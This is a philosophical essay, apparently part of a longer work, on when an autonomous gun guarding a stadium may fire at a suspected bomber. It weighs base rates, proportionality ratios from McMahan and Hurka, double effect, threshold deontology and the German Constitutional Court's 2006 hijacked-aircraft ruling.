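Critics of the fact-relative sense say that it cannot guide anyone, because an officer told to shoot only real bombers still has to act on what he can find out. That is a good reason to write rules in terms of evidence and to blame people only for what they could have known. But the facts still matter to the person targeted. De Menezes had done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, and strong evidence against him could not have taken it away. A passenger who knew the truth would have been right to try to protect him.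 De Menezes's family had a claim to an apology and compensation whether or not any officer deserved blame.

The evidence used to judge whether a killing was permissible should also include what the organisation knew and could easily have passed on to the person who fired. The firearms officers could reasonably have thought they were facing a bomber, but the police as a whole had information showing that the identification was doubtful. If only the officers' evidence counted, an organisation could make a killing permissible by keeping its doubts from the person who fires, and would have a reason to do so.

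The same applies to the stadium gun. If its program uses only the scanner's 99 per cent detection rate, shooting a flagged man may seem well justified. The people who installed it can work out that at least 98 per cent of flagged people are innocent, so on their evidence the shot is clearly wrong. Chapa argues that armed forces have a duty to improve the evidence their commanders rely on, because better predictions bring what seems permissible closer to what is permissible. For the gun, this would mean including the base rate in its calculation and measuring how often the scanner flags innocent people in real crowds.

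In *Law and Morality at War* (2017), the legal scholar Adil Haque argues that attackers must presume a person to be a civilian unless they have strong enough reason to believe otherwise. He distinguishes doubt about whether someone is a civilian from doubt about how many bystanders an attack will harm. A soldier who aims at a person is deliberately killing him, and deliberately killing a possibly innocent person requires more justification than failing to save one. The military value of a successful attack therefore cannot simply make up for weak evidence about the target.

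Haque's view seems right, at least in ruling out "more likely than not" as the standard. If a weapon could fire whenever someone was more likely than not to be an attacker, up to half of the people it killed could be innocent. But the view does not give an exact percentage, and there is also disagreement about whether the required certainty should fall when a bomb threatens many people.

The legal rule on doubt sets no percentage threshold, and some doubt almost always remains in war. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. An alert that is wrong 98 per cent of the time leaves substantial doubt on any reading of that term.

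### Must the weapon itself distinguish?

Nathan Wood, who argued that autonomous weapons should not kill when wounding would do, defends their legality in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. Critics say these weapons break the principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Wood replies that the principle governs how people use weapons. Rifles and bombs cannot tell civilians from fighters at all, yet they are legal because people can direct them at lawful targets. In his view, an autonomous weapon's limitations restrict where people may use it but do not make it illegal everywhere.

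Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. An attacker could bomb it, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone would kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood supposes that the command centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths.

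Wood argues that the drone is not an agent and so cannot carry out an attack. The only attack is by the person who sends it, and he directs it at the command centre. Wood therefore denies that the drone is unlawful, even if it seems to target civilians whom the bomb would kill only incidentally. If the person may use the bomb, he may use the drone, and he would normally have to choose the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

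The conclusion is persuasive in this example. It would be strange to reject the drone because it would mistake some of the cleaners for soldiers, and instead use a bomb that would kill them all. But the argument depends on the building being a lawful target whoever is inside, and on the alternative being a lawful attack that would kill more civilians.

The stadium is not a lawful target, and nobody could justify bombing the queue. The gun may attack only the bomber, so if it shoots a man with a bulky coat and no bomb, it has hit no lawful target. Wood might reply that the operator directed the gun at whatever bomber came through the gates, and that the man's death was a foreseeable side effect. But by that reasoning almost any weapon would count as directed at a lawful target, even a gun that shoots spectators at random, as long as its operator hoped it would hit the bomber.

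The law is stricter than that, as Wood recognises, because it forbids weapons and methods that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. When the objective is one person in a crowd, directing the gun at him requires selecting him correctly. A gun whose alerts are nearly always false cannot do this at a stadium, even if it works well against tanks in a desert. Wood's general claim that legality depends on the use therefore still holds, but his defence of the drone does not apply to the queue.

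Wood's advice for wars in which fighters wear ordinary clothes fits the stadium better. When a person's status is in doubt, soldiers should often hold their fire until he does something violent that shows he is taking part in the fighting. A machine could do the same by checking whether someone is armed and pointing the weapon at people. Wood admits that this test would miss lookouts, people who call in mortar strikes by phone and people who plant bombs. It would work against a gunman at the gates, who has to raise his rifle before he can shoot, but it might fail against a suicide bomber, who may do nothing visibly violent until he presses the switch.

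Wood's view that the attack is the act of the person who sends the weapon also limits the excuses open to the operator of the stadium gun. She has no evidence about anyone in the queue when she turns it on, but she can find out how often the scanner flags innocent people and roughly how rare bombers are. If those figures show that most of the people the gun shoots will be innocent, she cannot excuse the first death as an unforeseeable mistake.

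## Estimating and weighing the harm to bystanders

We assume here that the gun above the gates has selected the right man, that he has a real bomb, and that nobody can stop him with less force. Someone must still predict how many bystanders the shot will hurt and then decide whether that is too many.

### Predicting the harm

Military staffs call predicting this harm collateral damage estimation. The estimate has to allow for uncertainty about both the weapon's effects and the people nearby, and a single number can hide that uncertainty. For example, a shot might have an estimated 80 per cent chance of hurting no bystander, a 15 per cent chance of killing one, and a 5 per cent chance of starting a panic in which six people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 6, or 0.45. The panic accounts for two thirds of that total, although it is the least likely outcome, and a program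 that only tracked the bullet would leave it out.

Zając calls estimating the harm to bystanders a matter of physics, not ethics. Commanders already use software for it, and he notes that even sceptics of autonomous weapons, such as Daniele Amoroso, do not question a machine's ability to make basic estimates. This concession is sensible because where a bullet goes does not depend on anyone's values, and engineers can check predictions against tests. A program also has no motive to lower the estimate to fit a set limit, as a pilot who wants his strike to go ahead might.

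Indirect harm is harder to estimate. An attack on a bridge might also knock out a nearby power plant, and people might die days later because they could not call an ambulance. Zając thinks such deaths must count. He suggests storing the locations of power plants, hospitals and similar sites in the weapon's memory, since they rarely move. This would not work for a stadium, where most of the indirect harm would come from a crowd whose position keeps changing.

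Bystanders move little during a bullet's flight. A bullet covers 50 metres in a sixteenth of a second, and in that time a person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves about nine centimetres. Movement is a bigger problem for slower weapons. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a child walking into a building after someone has launched a weapon at it, and asks whether the weapon should be able to abort or change course. A bullet cannot be recalled, but an autonomous gun can keep monitoring the area until the instant it fires.

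The prediction becomes much less accurate once people hear the shot. How a crowd moves then depends on what people think has happened, whether they can see a way out and whether they have lost sight of their children. Some will run from the noise while others further back, who haven't heard it, keep pushing forward. Developers can study past crushes, but they have few or no records of a machine shooting someone in a queue. After the first shot, any earlier estimate of the harm from a second is out of date.

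The program may also miss a child standing behind an adult, and its figure for the size of the bomb is only a guess, so it cannot determine with certainty who would be in danger if the gun did not fire. Software can still be used, but its estimate for a packed gate should have a much wider margin of error than its estimate for an empty car park, and whoever relies on the estimate needs to see that margin.

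### Harm that is foreseen but not intended

Most defences of collateral harm rest on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending harm, as an end or as a means, is worse than merely foreseeing it as a side effect. Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), gives the standard wartime contrast between bombing civilians to break a country's morale and bombing an arms factory knowing that some people nearby will die. One test is whether the attack would still succeed if the civilians escaped. The bombing meant to break morale would fail, but the factory raid would still work. Likewise, if the woman beside the bomber stepped clear, the shot would still achieve its purpose.

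The doctrine has to apply to the people who install the gun, because the gun has no intentions. The installers intend to stop bombers, and they foresee that the gun will sometimes kill someone else.

Is that difference enough to justify killing her? In *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* (2023), Trumbull argues that double effect cannot justify attacks that will foreseeably harm innocent civilians, because people lose their right to life only by doing something morally relevant. The woman in the queue has only bought a ticket, so on this view she keeps that right. In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (2010), the philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts that innocent people keep this right, but thinks the need to prevent a much greater harm can override it.

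Trumbull's objection works against anyone who thinks a good intention settles the matter. It is weaker against McMahan, who never claims that the woman has forfeited anything. Vallentyne (2022), in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, believes in a near-absolute prohibition on harming innocent bystanders, and therefore very much doubts that targeted killing is permissible in practice. But nearly every shot near other people carries some risk to them. If an absolute ban covers tiny risks, it forbids the shot even when 50 people will otherwise die. If it does not, someone has to say how much risk is acceptable, which is the question proportionality was supposed to answer.

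Some philosophers have tried to judge harm without considering intentions. Frances Kamm proposed a test based on how the harm comes about. Hurka objects that her test would forbid a raid if a piece of the bomb killed a civilian but allow it if a piece of the factory did. At the gates, the test would treat a death caused by the bullet differently from a death caused by a chip of concrete, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter.

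### Hurka on what counts and how much

Hurka counts a good result in an attack's favour only if it belongs to the just causes of the war, with some allowance for reducing the attacker's own losses and costs. The Second World War helped to end the Depression, for example, but he thinks economic recovery could never justify killing anyone. He places no such restriction on harms, so damage to the economy does count against a war.

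For the stadium gun, preventing deaths and injuries would count as a benefit, but collecting data that helps the manufacturer improve its product or earning income from a match that goes ahead would not. All kinds of harm count, however, including broken ribs in a crush and the distress of children who see a man shot. In war, Hurka would also count deterring future aggression as a benefit once there is a sufficient reason to fight, whereas the policing standard excludes deterrence. In another paper, *Proportionality and Necessity*, he gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces.

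Hurka argues that a state may kill almost any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own people. It may also give its own civilians somewhat more weight than enemy civilians, as long as it is not targeting them. He finds the choice between its own soldiers and enemy civilians harder. The soldiers are its own citizens, which is a reason to favour them, but they have accepted a risk of death that the civilians have not. Hurka thinks these considerations roughly cancel out, so the state should give their lives about equal weight. He allows that killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers need not be disproportionate, but holds that killing significantly more civilians than the number of soldiers saved is wrong.

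Zając applies Hurka's rule to a real case. An American captain was under fire and had two wounded men. After trying other ways to drive out the people inside a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and her child were there. The mother and child both died. Hurka's rule permits this if the wounded men would otherwise have died. If the building had contained two mothers with two children each, Zając says, the captain would have had to hold fire, even though his men might die.

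Hurka applies the same rule to NATO's air war over Kosovo, where pilots flew above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate. He doubts that occasionally flying lower would have caused more NATO deaths than it prevented among civilians. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no crew to protect. A less accurate shot that protects the stadium gun from damage saves only money. Hurka gives money some weight, since nobody could require a state to spend billions to save a few people, but replacing a gun would cost far less.

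*Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants*, a reply to Hurka and Kamm, disputes the idea that soldiers should give more weight to civilians from their own country. The dispute concerns war and hardly arises at a football ground, where the organisers owe protection to everyone they let in, including the away supporters.

### McMahan's two kinds of proportionality

One shot can kill both a bomber and a bystander, but the justification for killing each is different. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, calls the limit on harming people who are liable "narrow proportionality" and the limit on harming people who are not "wide proportionality". The narrow limit allows a defender to kill several murderers to save one victim, so killing one bomber who threatens 50 people easily satisfies it.

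The wide limit is much stricter, because harming an innocent person requires a lesser-evil justification. The shot has to prevent substantially more harm than it causes, so saving slightly more innocent people than it kills is not enough.

This distinction can matter even when the gun has identified the right rucksack. If someone tricked the man into carrying it and he does not know that it contains a bomb, he is probably not liable to be killed, and his death must be counted with the woman's when weighing the harm against the lives saved. This would probably not change the answer if 40 lives were at stake, but it might if there were only two.

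McMahan gives a rough numerical estimate of the wide limit. He starts with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would divert it, but McMahan suspects that far fewer would do so to save only three or four. Many people also think it is worse to create a new danger than to redirect an existing one, and firing a bullet creates one. He concludes that ordinary intuitions may allow a soldier to kill one innocent civilian as a side effect only if doing so saves six or more.

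McMahan also considers much more permissive assumptions, under which people may kill up to two bystanders while saving their own lives and can pass this permission on to the soldiers who defend them. If shared citizenship lets the soldiers go a little further, they might be allowed to kill three enemy civilians to save one of their own. He finds the strict assumptions more plausible.

For a shot expected to save 40 lives, the strict ratio would allow between six and seven expected bystander deaths, while the permissive one would allow 120. The reasons for the permissive ratio depend on people giving priority to themselves or their own side. They do not apply in the stadium, because the organisers are acting for the woman in the line of fire as much as for anyone in the stands. The strict ratio is therefore the better guide, although its exact value of six rests on a guess about how people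 would answer a thought experiment.

Programmers might prefer a simpler rule, that the gain from an attack must outweigh the harm. Winter's *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018) treats proportionality as a fundamentally utilitarian principle of this kind. Taken literally, this rule would permit a shot that saves 40 people and kills 39 others. McMahan's approach would not permit that shot, because he thinks the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save.

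### What "excessive" means

The law prohibits "excessive" civilian harm rather than setting a ratio because, according to Zając, its drafters knew that nobody could weigh such harm precisely against military advantage. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive". The military lawyer Gary Solis concludes that close cases are not violations, so on his reading soldiers may go ahead unless the attack is plainly wrong.

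The ICRC's commentary on the treaty seems stricter because it recommends putting civilians' interests first when there is reason to hesitate. Zając replies that this applies to doubt about whether the harm is excessive, so it still allows some disproportion.

Adil Haque, who also argued for a strong presumption that people are civilians, reverses the burden of proof. In a passage that Zając quotes, he argues that because harming civilians is wrong unless it is proportionate, soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate.

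The strict and permissive views disagree about cases in the middle of the range. A shot expected to save 40 lives and kill 0.45 bystanders would pass almost any test short of a ban on harming bystanders. If it were expected to kill 130 bystanders, it would fail even McMahan's permissive ratio. If it were expected to kill ten, it would save four lives for each one lost, which is too few on the strict view but more than enough on the permissive one. The legal reading would probably allow this shot because the harm is not plainly excessive, while Haque's rule would forbid it.

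There are good reasons to prefer Haque's rule for a machine, even though holding fire can also lead to deaths. If the gun does not shoot because philosophers disagree about a ratio, the bomb may kill 50 people. This danger is serious, and it is greater here than in an ordinary battle, where a commander who skips one attack can often try again later. But vague limits tend to favour whoever is shooting. Zając reports that commanders overrate the military value of attacks they want to make, and designers could have similar motives for interpreting the limits loosely. The rule will also rarely stop the gun from shooting a real bomber if a reliable estimate puts the harm below one expected death.

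Using labels instead of numbers still leaves the assessment vague. J. D. Wright proposed rating both the expected harm and the military advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Substantial harm for a marginal advantage is excessive, while marginal harm for a substantial advantage is acceptable. If both are moderate, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in a counterinsurgency. Zając points out that people will argue about what "moderate" means.

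Hurka and McMahan also object to measuring the benefit as military advantage. An advantage has moral value only if the side that gains it is fighting for something good, so helping the Nazis win a battle could not make up for even one civilian death. The stadium case avoids this problem because the benefit is the lives saved, but someone still has to decide how many serious injuries are as bad as one death.

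### People the shot may save

In a queue, the bystanders and the people saved are largely the same people, but they are counted separately in all these ratios. The woman beside the bomber is in danger from the bullet but in much more danger from the bomb.

Exposing a bystander to the weapon's bullet is easier to justify when the shot also protects her from the attacker. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, says that the least controversial reason for harming a person who has done nothing to make herself liable is to spare her a greater harm. In a 2016 chapter, he adds that when the same people suffer the harm and receive the benefit, the benefit may only need to equal the harm, rather than substantially exceed it.

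In a 2010 article, McMahan calls people "expected beneficiaries" when an action lowers their overall risk even though it exposes them to a new danger. He imagines a government that imprisons 100 innocent civilians and plans to kill 50 of them at random. Soldiers can stop this in two ways. The first will kill five of the prisoners as a side effect, and the second will kill five neutral people instead. He thinks the first is easier to justify, because it reduces each prisoner's chance of dying from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, while the second harms neutral people without benefiting them.

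Whether the woman in the queue is an expected beneficiary depends on how likely the man is to be a bomber, so this paragraph does not assume that he is one. Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of dying if he is a bomber and the gun does not fire. The shot has a 20 per cent chance of killing her and a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop the attack. If *p* is the chance that the man is a bomber, her risk of dying without the shot is 0.9*p*.

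If the weapon fires, she has a 0.2 chance of dying from the bullet. If she survives the bullet (a 0.8 chance), she can still die if the man is a bomber, the shot fails and the bomb kills her, which adds 0.8 × *p* × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.072*p*. The shot is therefore in her interest only if her chance of dying without it, 0.9*p*, is greater than 0.2 + 0.072*p*, so *p* must be above about 24 per cent.

| Chance the man is a bomber | Her risk of death without the shot | Her risk of death with the shot |
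|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (scanner alert only) | 1.7% | 20.1% |
| 17% (alert, and he turns away from a guard) | 15.3% | 21.2% |
| 24.2% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 45% | 23.6% |
| 99.9% (alert, and a visible device) | 89.9% | 27.2% |

The percentages in brackets come from the invented evidence given earlier, for a match with one bomber. If the gun fired on the scanner alert alone, she would be about 12 times as likely to die.

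The 24 per cent threshold marks only when the shot is in her interest, and it would be a terrible standard for deciding whether to shoot the man. If the gun fired at everyone with a 25 per cent chance of being a bomber, three out of four people it shot would be innocent. A more accurate gun would make this worse, because it would lower the threshold without making the man any more likely to be a bomber. If the shot had only a 5 per cent chance of killing her, it would be in her interest whenever the man had more than about a 6 per cent chance of being a bomber.

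Saying that the shot benefits her is also problematic even when he is certainly a bomber. If 100 women were each in her position beside a real bomber, 90 would die without any shots. With the shots, bullets would kill 20 and bombs about seven more. But about two of the 20 killed by bullets would have survived the explosion, so the shots would harm those two without benefiting them.

Nobody could have identified those two beforehand, so each woman would still have good reason to want the shot. That is a strong argument for taking it, but she has not consented, because nobody has asked her and she did not agree to it by buying a ticket.

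### People outside the blast

A steward may be standing far enough behind the bomber to survive the explosion but still be in the path of a stray bullet. If the shot has a 1 per cent chance of killing him, it raises his risk of death from zero to 1 per cent, however likely it is that the target is a bomber. The shot cannot benefit him, so it can be justified only by the other people it may save. If the expected number of lives saved is 40, a 1 per cent risk to one man would easily pass McMahan's strict test.

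If the danger has to fall on either the steward or the woman, the idea of expected beneficiaries suggests that it should fall on her, because she stands to gain. But in McMahan's prison example five people die either way, so it does not settle how much extra risk she should bear to protect the steward. Adding ten percentage points to her risk to remove one from his would be a bad trade. The gun would also have to estimate who was inside the blast area, which depends on a bomb it may not be able to detect.

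### Human shields

The bomber wants to kill the people in the queue, so they are not human shields in the usual sense. He would be using a human shield if he held a spectator against his chest, hoping to stop the gun from firing. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians this way, but even if one side does so, the other side keeps its duties towards them.

Some writers think the attacker's wrongdoing should make bystanders' deaths count for less. Hurka quotes Paul Ramsey, who argued that the Viet Cong were responsible for placing peasants within range of American fire, and that any other conclusion would reward an enemy for putting missile bases in cities. An American artillery commander made a similar argument near Nasiriyah in 2003, when Iraqi soldiers drew the fighting into the city.

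Hurka rejects the most extreme version of this view, in which another person's wrongful choice removes all of our responsibility. Under that version, proportionality would restrict almost nothing, because almost every death in a just war follows from the enemy's wrongful decision to resist. But he thinks that voluntary shields, who choose to stand around a target, take on some of the responsibility for their own deaths, so their lives count for less. They still count for something, so an attacker choosing between two equally valuable targets should pick the one without shields. He leaves open how to weigh the lives of involuntary shields.

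A spectator whom the bomber has grabbed should count in full. His guilt is a reason to blame him for her death, but she is no less innocent because he grabbed her. Ramsey's worry about rewarding the attacker is exaggerated, because giving her full weight does not rule out shooting the bomber. A shot that will probably kill her but is expected to save 40 other people would still pass McMahan's strict test. She is also pressed against the bomb and will almost certainly die if it goes off, so even a shot that is very dangerous to her may be her best chance of survival.

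Harm to an accomplice who deliberately steps in front of the bomber might count for less. But he could look like a frightened spectator who has stepped the wrong way when seen from above the gates, so the people who set up the gun should configure it to give full weight to harm to anyone in the line of fire.

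## When a correct shot prevents massive harm and a mistake is costly

If the man at the gate is certainly a bomber, the danger to the queue is the main thing to weigh against the lives the shot would save. In practice, the gun's operators would have only a probability that he is one, and a mistaken shot would kill an innocent man and endanger the people around him.

### A calculation for one shot

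Let *p* be the chance that the selected man is the attacker, *q* the chance that the shot stops him, and *N* the number of people his bomb would kill. The expected number of lives saved is *pqN*. There is also a chance of 1 − *p* that the gun kills an innocent man, and an expected number of bystander deaths, *c*, whoever he is. Finally, let *w* be the number of deaths a shot must prevent to justify killing one innocent person. The shot passes if

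*pqN* > *w*(1 − *p* + *c*)

Rearranging this gives the chance that *p* must exceed:

*p* > *w*(1 + *c*) ÷ (*qN* + *w*)

Suppose the bomb would kill 50 people, the shot has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, the expected number of bystander deaths is 0.5, and *w* is five. The bar is then 7.5 ÷ 50, or 15 per cent. If *w* is one, so that every death counts the same, the bar falls to about 3 per cent.

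| People the bomb would kill | Bar if *w* = 5 | Bar if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible to meet | 79% |
| 10 | 54% | 15% |
| 50 | 15% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 1.6% | 0.3% |

When only one life is at stake and *w* is five, the formula sets the bar at 127 per cent, so no evidence against the man could be strong enough. The bar is this high because the shot endangers the queue. Even if he is certainly an attacker, the shot would on average save 0.9 lives and kill 0.5 bystanders, fewer than two lives saved for each one lost.

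If guards would stop the bomber 70 per cent of the time anyway, *q* should be only 0.2, the difference the gun makes. With 50 lives at stake and *w* at five, this raises the threshold from 15 to 50 per cent.

### What high stakes excuse

Raising *N* always lowers the bar. A bigger bomb therefore justifies more danger to bystanders, which most people would accept, but it also justifies shooting on weaker evidence. At a bar of 15 per cent, as many as 17 of every 20 people the gun shoots could be innocent. That bar is even lower than the 24 per cent at which the shot became a good risk for the woman beside the bomber.

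If the bomb would kill 500 people, the scanner's alert alone would be enough to justify firing, even though only 1.9 per cent of alerts are correct at a match where a bomber is present. At that match, the gun would shoot about 50 innocent people and kill about 25 bystanders to save roughly 445 others.

Whoever estimates *N* therefore strongly influences the standard of evidence, and nobody can see how big a hidden bomb is. Assuming 500 deaths instead of 50 lowers that standard from 15 per cent to 1.6 per cent. This makes assuming the worst reckless when police are deciding whether to shoot, although it is cautious when they are deciding whether to search a bag.

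The formula gives a wrongly selected man the same weight as a bystander, and there is good reason to doubt that it should. The gun would follow him if he stepped aside, but it would not follow the woman in the queue. On Haque's view, deliberately killing a possibly innocent person needs more justification than endangering bystanders, so the wrongly selected man would get a larger weight of his own, *v*. The bar becomes (*v* + *wc*) ÷ (*qN* + *v*). With 50 lives at stake and *w* still at five, a *v* of 50 raises the bar to 55 per cent, and a *v* of 500 raises it to 92 per cent.

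For any fixed weight *v*, a large enough bomb still makes the *p* required to shoot very low. With *v* at 500 and 5,000 lives at stake, the required *p* is back down to 10 per cent. Anyone who thinks the gun should never shoot a man who is probably innocent needs a separate minimum for *p* that does not fall as *N* rises.

### From one shot to 10,000 matches

The people who install the gun are choosing a policy that may run for years. Suppose the gun guards 10,000 matches with 50,000 spectators at each, and one of the 500 million spectators is a bomber. Suppose also that the gun always spots the bomber and raises one false alarm per 100 million people. On average, it fires six times, once at the bomber and five times at innocent people. It saves an average of 45 lives and kills those five people and about three bystanders.

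The policy saves about 5.6 lives for each innocent person killed. It passes if the required ratio is five but fails if it is McMahan's six, and his figure is too rough to be decisive in a case this close.

The assumed error rate is also about 370 times lower than that of London's face recognition cameras, which wrongly flagged about one face in 270,000. At the cameras' rate, the gun would shoot about 1,850 innocent people and kill more than 900 bystanders to save the same 45 lives.

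Proving that a gun was accurate enough would be hard. If testers scan *n* people without a false alarm, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million, they would need to scan 300 million people, or 6,000 full stadiums, without a false alarm.

It is also uncertain whether the gun would save the 45 lives. A bomber who knows about it may attack the railway station instead, in which case the gun saves nobody but still raises false alarms. Knowing about the gun might also lead him to give up, which would save lives without a shot.

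In *Anton's Game*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2016) explores the shortcomings of simple expected-value reasoning for repeated risky choices, including the problem of sunk costs. Suppose the gun has shot five innocent people in its first 5,000 matches and has never encountered a bomber. Those deaths are evidence for stopping, because the gun has made twice as many mistakes as its makers predicted. They are no reason to keep it running, though the operators may feel they should continue so that those people did not die for nothing.

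### When every gun makes the same mistake

Very different risks can produce the same average of five false alarms. Suppose the gun makes no everyday mistakes, but there is a one in 400 chance that a clothing company will start selling a heated jacket whose wiring the software misclassifies as a bomb vest. If that happens, and 100 stadiums are using the same software one Saturday with 20 fans at each wearing the jacket, the guns will shoot 2,000 people in an afternoon. The expected number of wrongly selected people is still five (2,000 ÷ 400).

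The expected number of deaths is the same for this gun as for one that makes five scattered mistakes, but that number leaves out the people who would die because a burst of shootings overwhelmed hospitals and started stampedes at 100 grounds. The burst would also be much harder to predict, since testers could scan 300 million people before the jacket went on sale and find nothing wrong.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues warn in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a malfunction can set off a chain of unintended attacks. They adapt a method from climate policy that rates the likelihood and severity of harm, and add a check on how strong the evidence for those ratings is. That check matters for the jacket because the one in 400 figure would be little more than a guess.

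People can also share mistakes, as the soldiers in Gibraltar did after the same faulty briefing. But a marksman who hears that a colleague has just shot a man in a heated jacket will probably look more carefully at the next suspect. Engineers could build in similar caution by making every gun stop after the first shot until someone has checked whether the dead man had a bomb. Attackers who knew this could send one bomber ahead to trigger the pause and the others a few minutes later.

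A fair comparison between autonomous weapons and people counts all the innocent people each would kill over the same period. Supporters of the weapons often compare error rates instead, but a machine that is more accurate per shot may shoot more often. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint fire at ten drivers and are wrong about two. A machine that fires at 100 drivers and is wrong about five has a quarter of their error rate but kills more than twice as many innocent people. At a stadium, the human alternative is mostly guards who search bags and ask questions, and their false alarms usually delay somebody by a few minutes.

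### Do expected lives decide?

The simplest position is that the best policy is the one with the fewest expected deaths, which means setting *w* to one. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attribute this kind of argument to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends using robots in war as long as fewer people die than if humans fought. The position is serious because the 50 people a bomb would kill are just as innocent as anyone the gun might shoot by mistake, and it makes no difference to the victims whether a bomber or a policeman kills them.

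But at the 3 per cent bar, the gun would shoot about 30 innocent people for every real bomber. It would also kill about 15 bystanders, so 45 innocent people would die to save 45. On this view, the organisers would have done nothing wrong by replacing a murderer's killings with an equal number of their own. The view treats the wrongly selected man and the bystander alike and leaves out the stronger duty not to kill that McMahan relies on.

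It also makes firing a duty whenever the calculation comes out in favour of firing. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham (2019) argue that when killing is the lesser evil, it is often permissible but not required. So a marksman who held his fire because he could not bring himself to endanger the woman in the queue might have done nothing wrong. The designers of a gun cannot leave that choice open, because the program has to either fire or not. If firing is only permissible, they need a further reason to make the gun always fire in such cases.

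### Up to the point of catastrophe

Many philosophers accept threshold deontology, the view that killing innocent people is wrong even when it would save a larger number, unless enough lives are at stake. According to Lazar's *Risky Killing* (2017), philosophers who reject consequentialism about killing typically hold a closely related view, that intentionally violating someone's right to life is permissible, if at all, only to avert a rare and severe catastrophe.

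If the threshold is 1,000 lives, a bomb that would kill 50 people falls far below it, while a nuclear device would meet it. Critics ask why 1,000 deaths should permit what 999 do not. A defender can reply that many real distinctions have blurred edges, such as the one between a hill and a mountain. This is a fair reply, but programmers would still have to enter an exact number, and the gun would have to estimate whether an unseen bomb would kill that many people.

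A policy raises a further problem, because even small numbers of lives saved add up. Over a million matches with the same rate of attacks, the gun would save about 4,500 lives and wrongly select about 500 people. If saving 4,500 lives in total counted as averting a catastrophe, almost any gun would qualify if it ran for long enough. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to each attack separately, because the reason for relaxing the rule is that a single event is so extreme.

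The threshold is meant for intentional killing. For bystanders, many deontologists accept a much smaller ratio, such as McMahan's six to one. It is less obvious which rule covers a man the gun selects by mistake. He is like a bystander in that the installers do not want innocent people to die and his death does not further their plan. But the gun targets him in particular and will keep tracking him if he moves. The immediate aim of the shot is to kill him, even though he was misidentified, so he seems closer to the victim of an intentional killing. If that is right, a threshold deontologist could accept endangering the queue to stop a bomb that would kill 50 but still object to shooting on weak evidence.

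### The hijacked aircraft

Germany's Aviation Security Act once allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against people. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) struck down the provision in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. It held that, outside war, no law may authorise the state to kill innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground. The court voided the entire provision because the federal parliament had also lacked the power to pass it.

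The court's main reason was human dignity. Passengers on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens, and the hijackers treat them as objects. The state would also treat them as objects if it shot the plane down, because it would decide on its own to end their lives for the sake of others.

The judges rejected several replies to this argument. They called the idea that passengers consent by boarding an "entirely preposterous fiction". They also said it makes no difference if the passengers will die soon anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and because people on the ground can rarely be sure that everyone on board is doomed. They left open whether people might have a duty to sacrifice themselves if an attack threatened to destroy the state and its legal order.

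The court's claim that the state would be killing the passengers as a means to save others is doubtful, because shooting down the plane would work just as well if they were not on board. By the usual test for double effect, their deaths are a side effect. The court's point that the state owes the passengers protection is stronger, although the state also owes protection to the people on the ground, who may have decades left to live.

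The woman beside the bomber might survive the shot and be saved by it, whereas the passengers would almost certainly die if the state fired. She is more like someone on the ground who might be hit by falling wreckage, and the court was less absolute about such people. It required the state to consider them case by case, and noted advice not to shoot if debris was certain to harm people in a densely populated area. So even a ban on sacrificing innocent people can allow some risk to bystanders.

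This ruling gives more protection to the man selected by mistake. The court thought the state could shoot down a plane carrying only attackers without violating their dignity, because they are responsible for what they have started and can stop at any time. It also considered that the suspicion might be mistaken. People who meant no harm could respond to a warning by turning away or landing, so the judges thought it fair for those on board to bear the remaining risk of a mistake.

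A man with a medical pump under his coat has no such chance, because he does not know that the gun has selected him as a target. A warning might save him, but it would also prompt a real bomber to detonate the bomb. The court's reason for making suspects bear the consequences of doubt therefore does not apply to him, and he is as uninvolved in any attack as the passengers were.

The court also left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order to shoot anyway. The law could therefore forbid the shot but still show mercy to a minister who orders it in a desperate situation. An autonomous gun's program is more like the law than like the minister's decision, because somebody has to write down in advance when the gun will kill.

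### Sharing the risk fairly

Simpson and Müller reject both the idea that expected lives alone decide whether a robot may be used and the demand that robots never make a mistake. Nobody can build a bridge that will survive every possible flood, so engineers and regulators decide how reliable it has to be, which Simpson and Müller call its "tolerance level". For a malaria drug that sometimes causes hallucinations, the rate of bad reactions across many patients shows whether the drug is reliable enough, while a single reaction does not. A military robot's tolerance level would include how reliably it attacks only combatants, so their approach directly covers cases where the robot selects the wrong person. They suggest that it could be permissible to use a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

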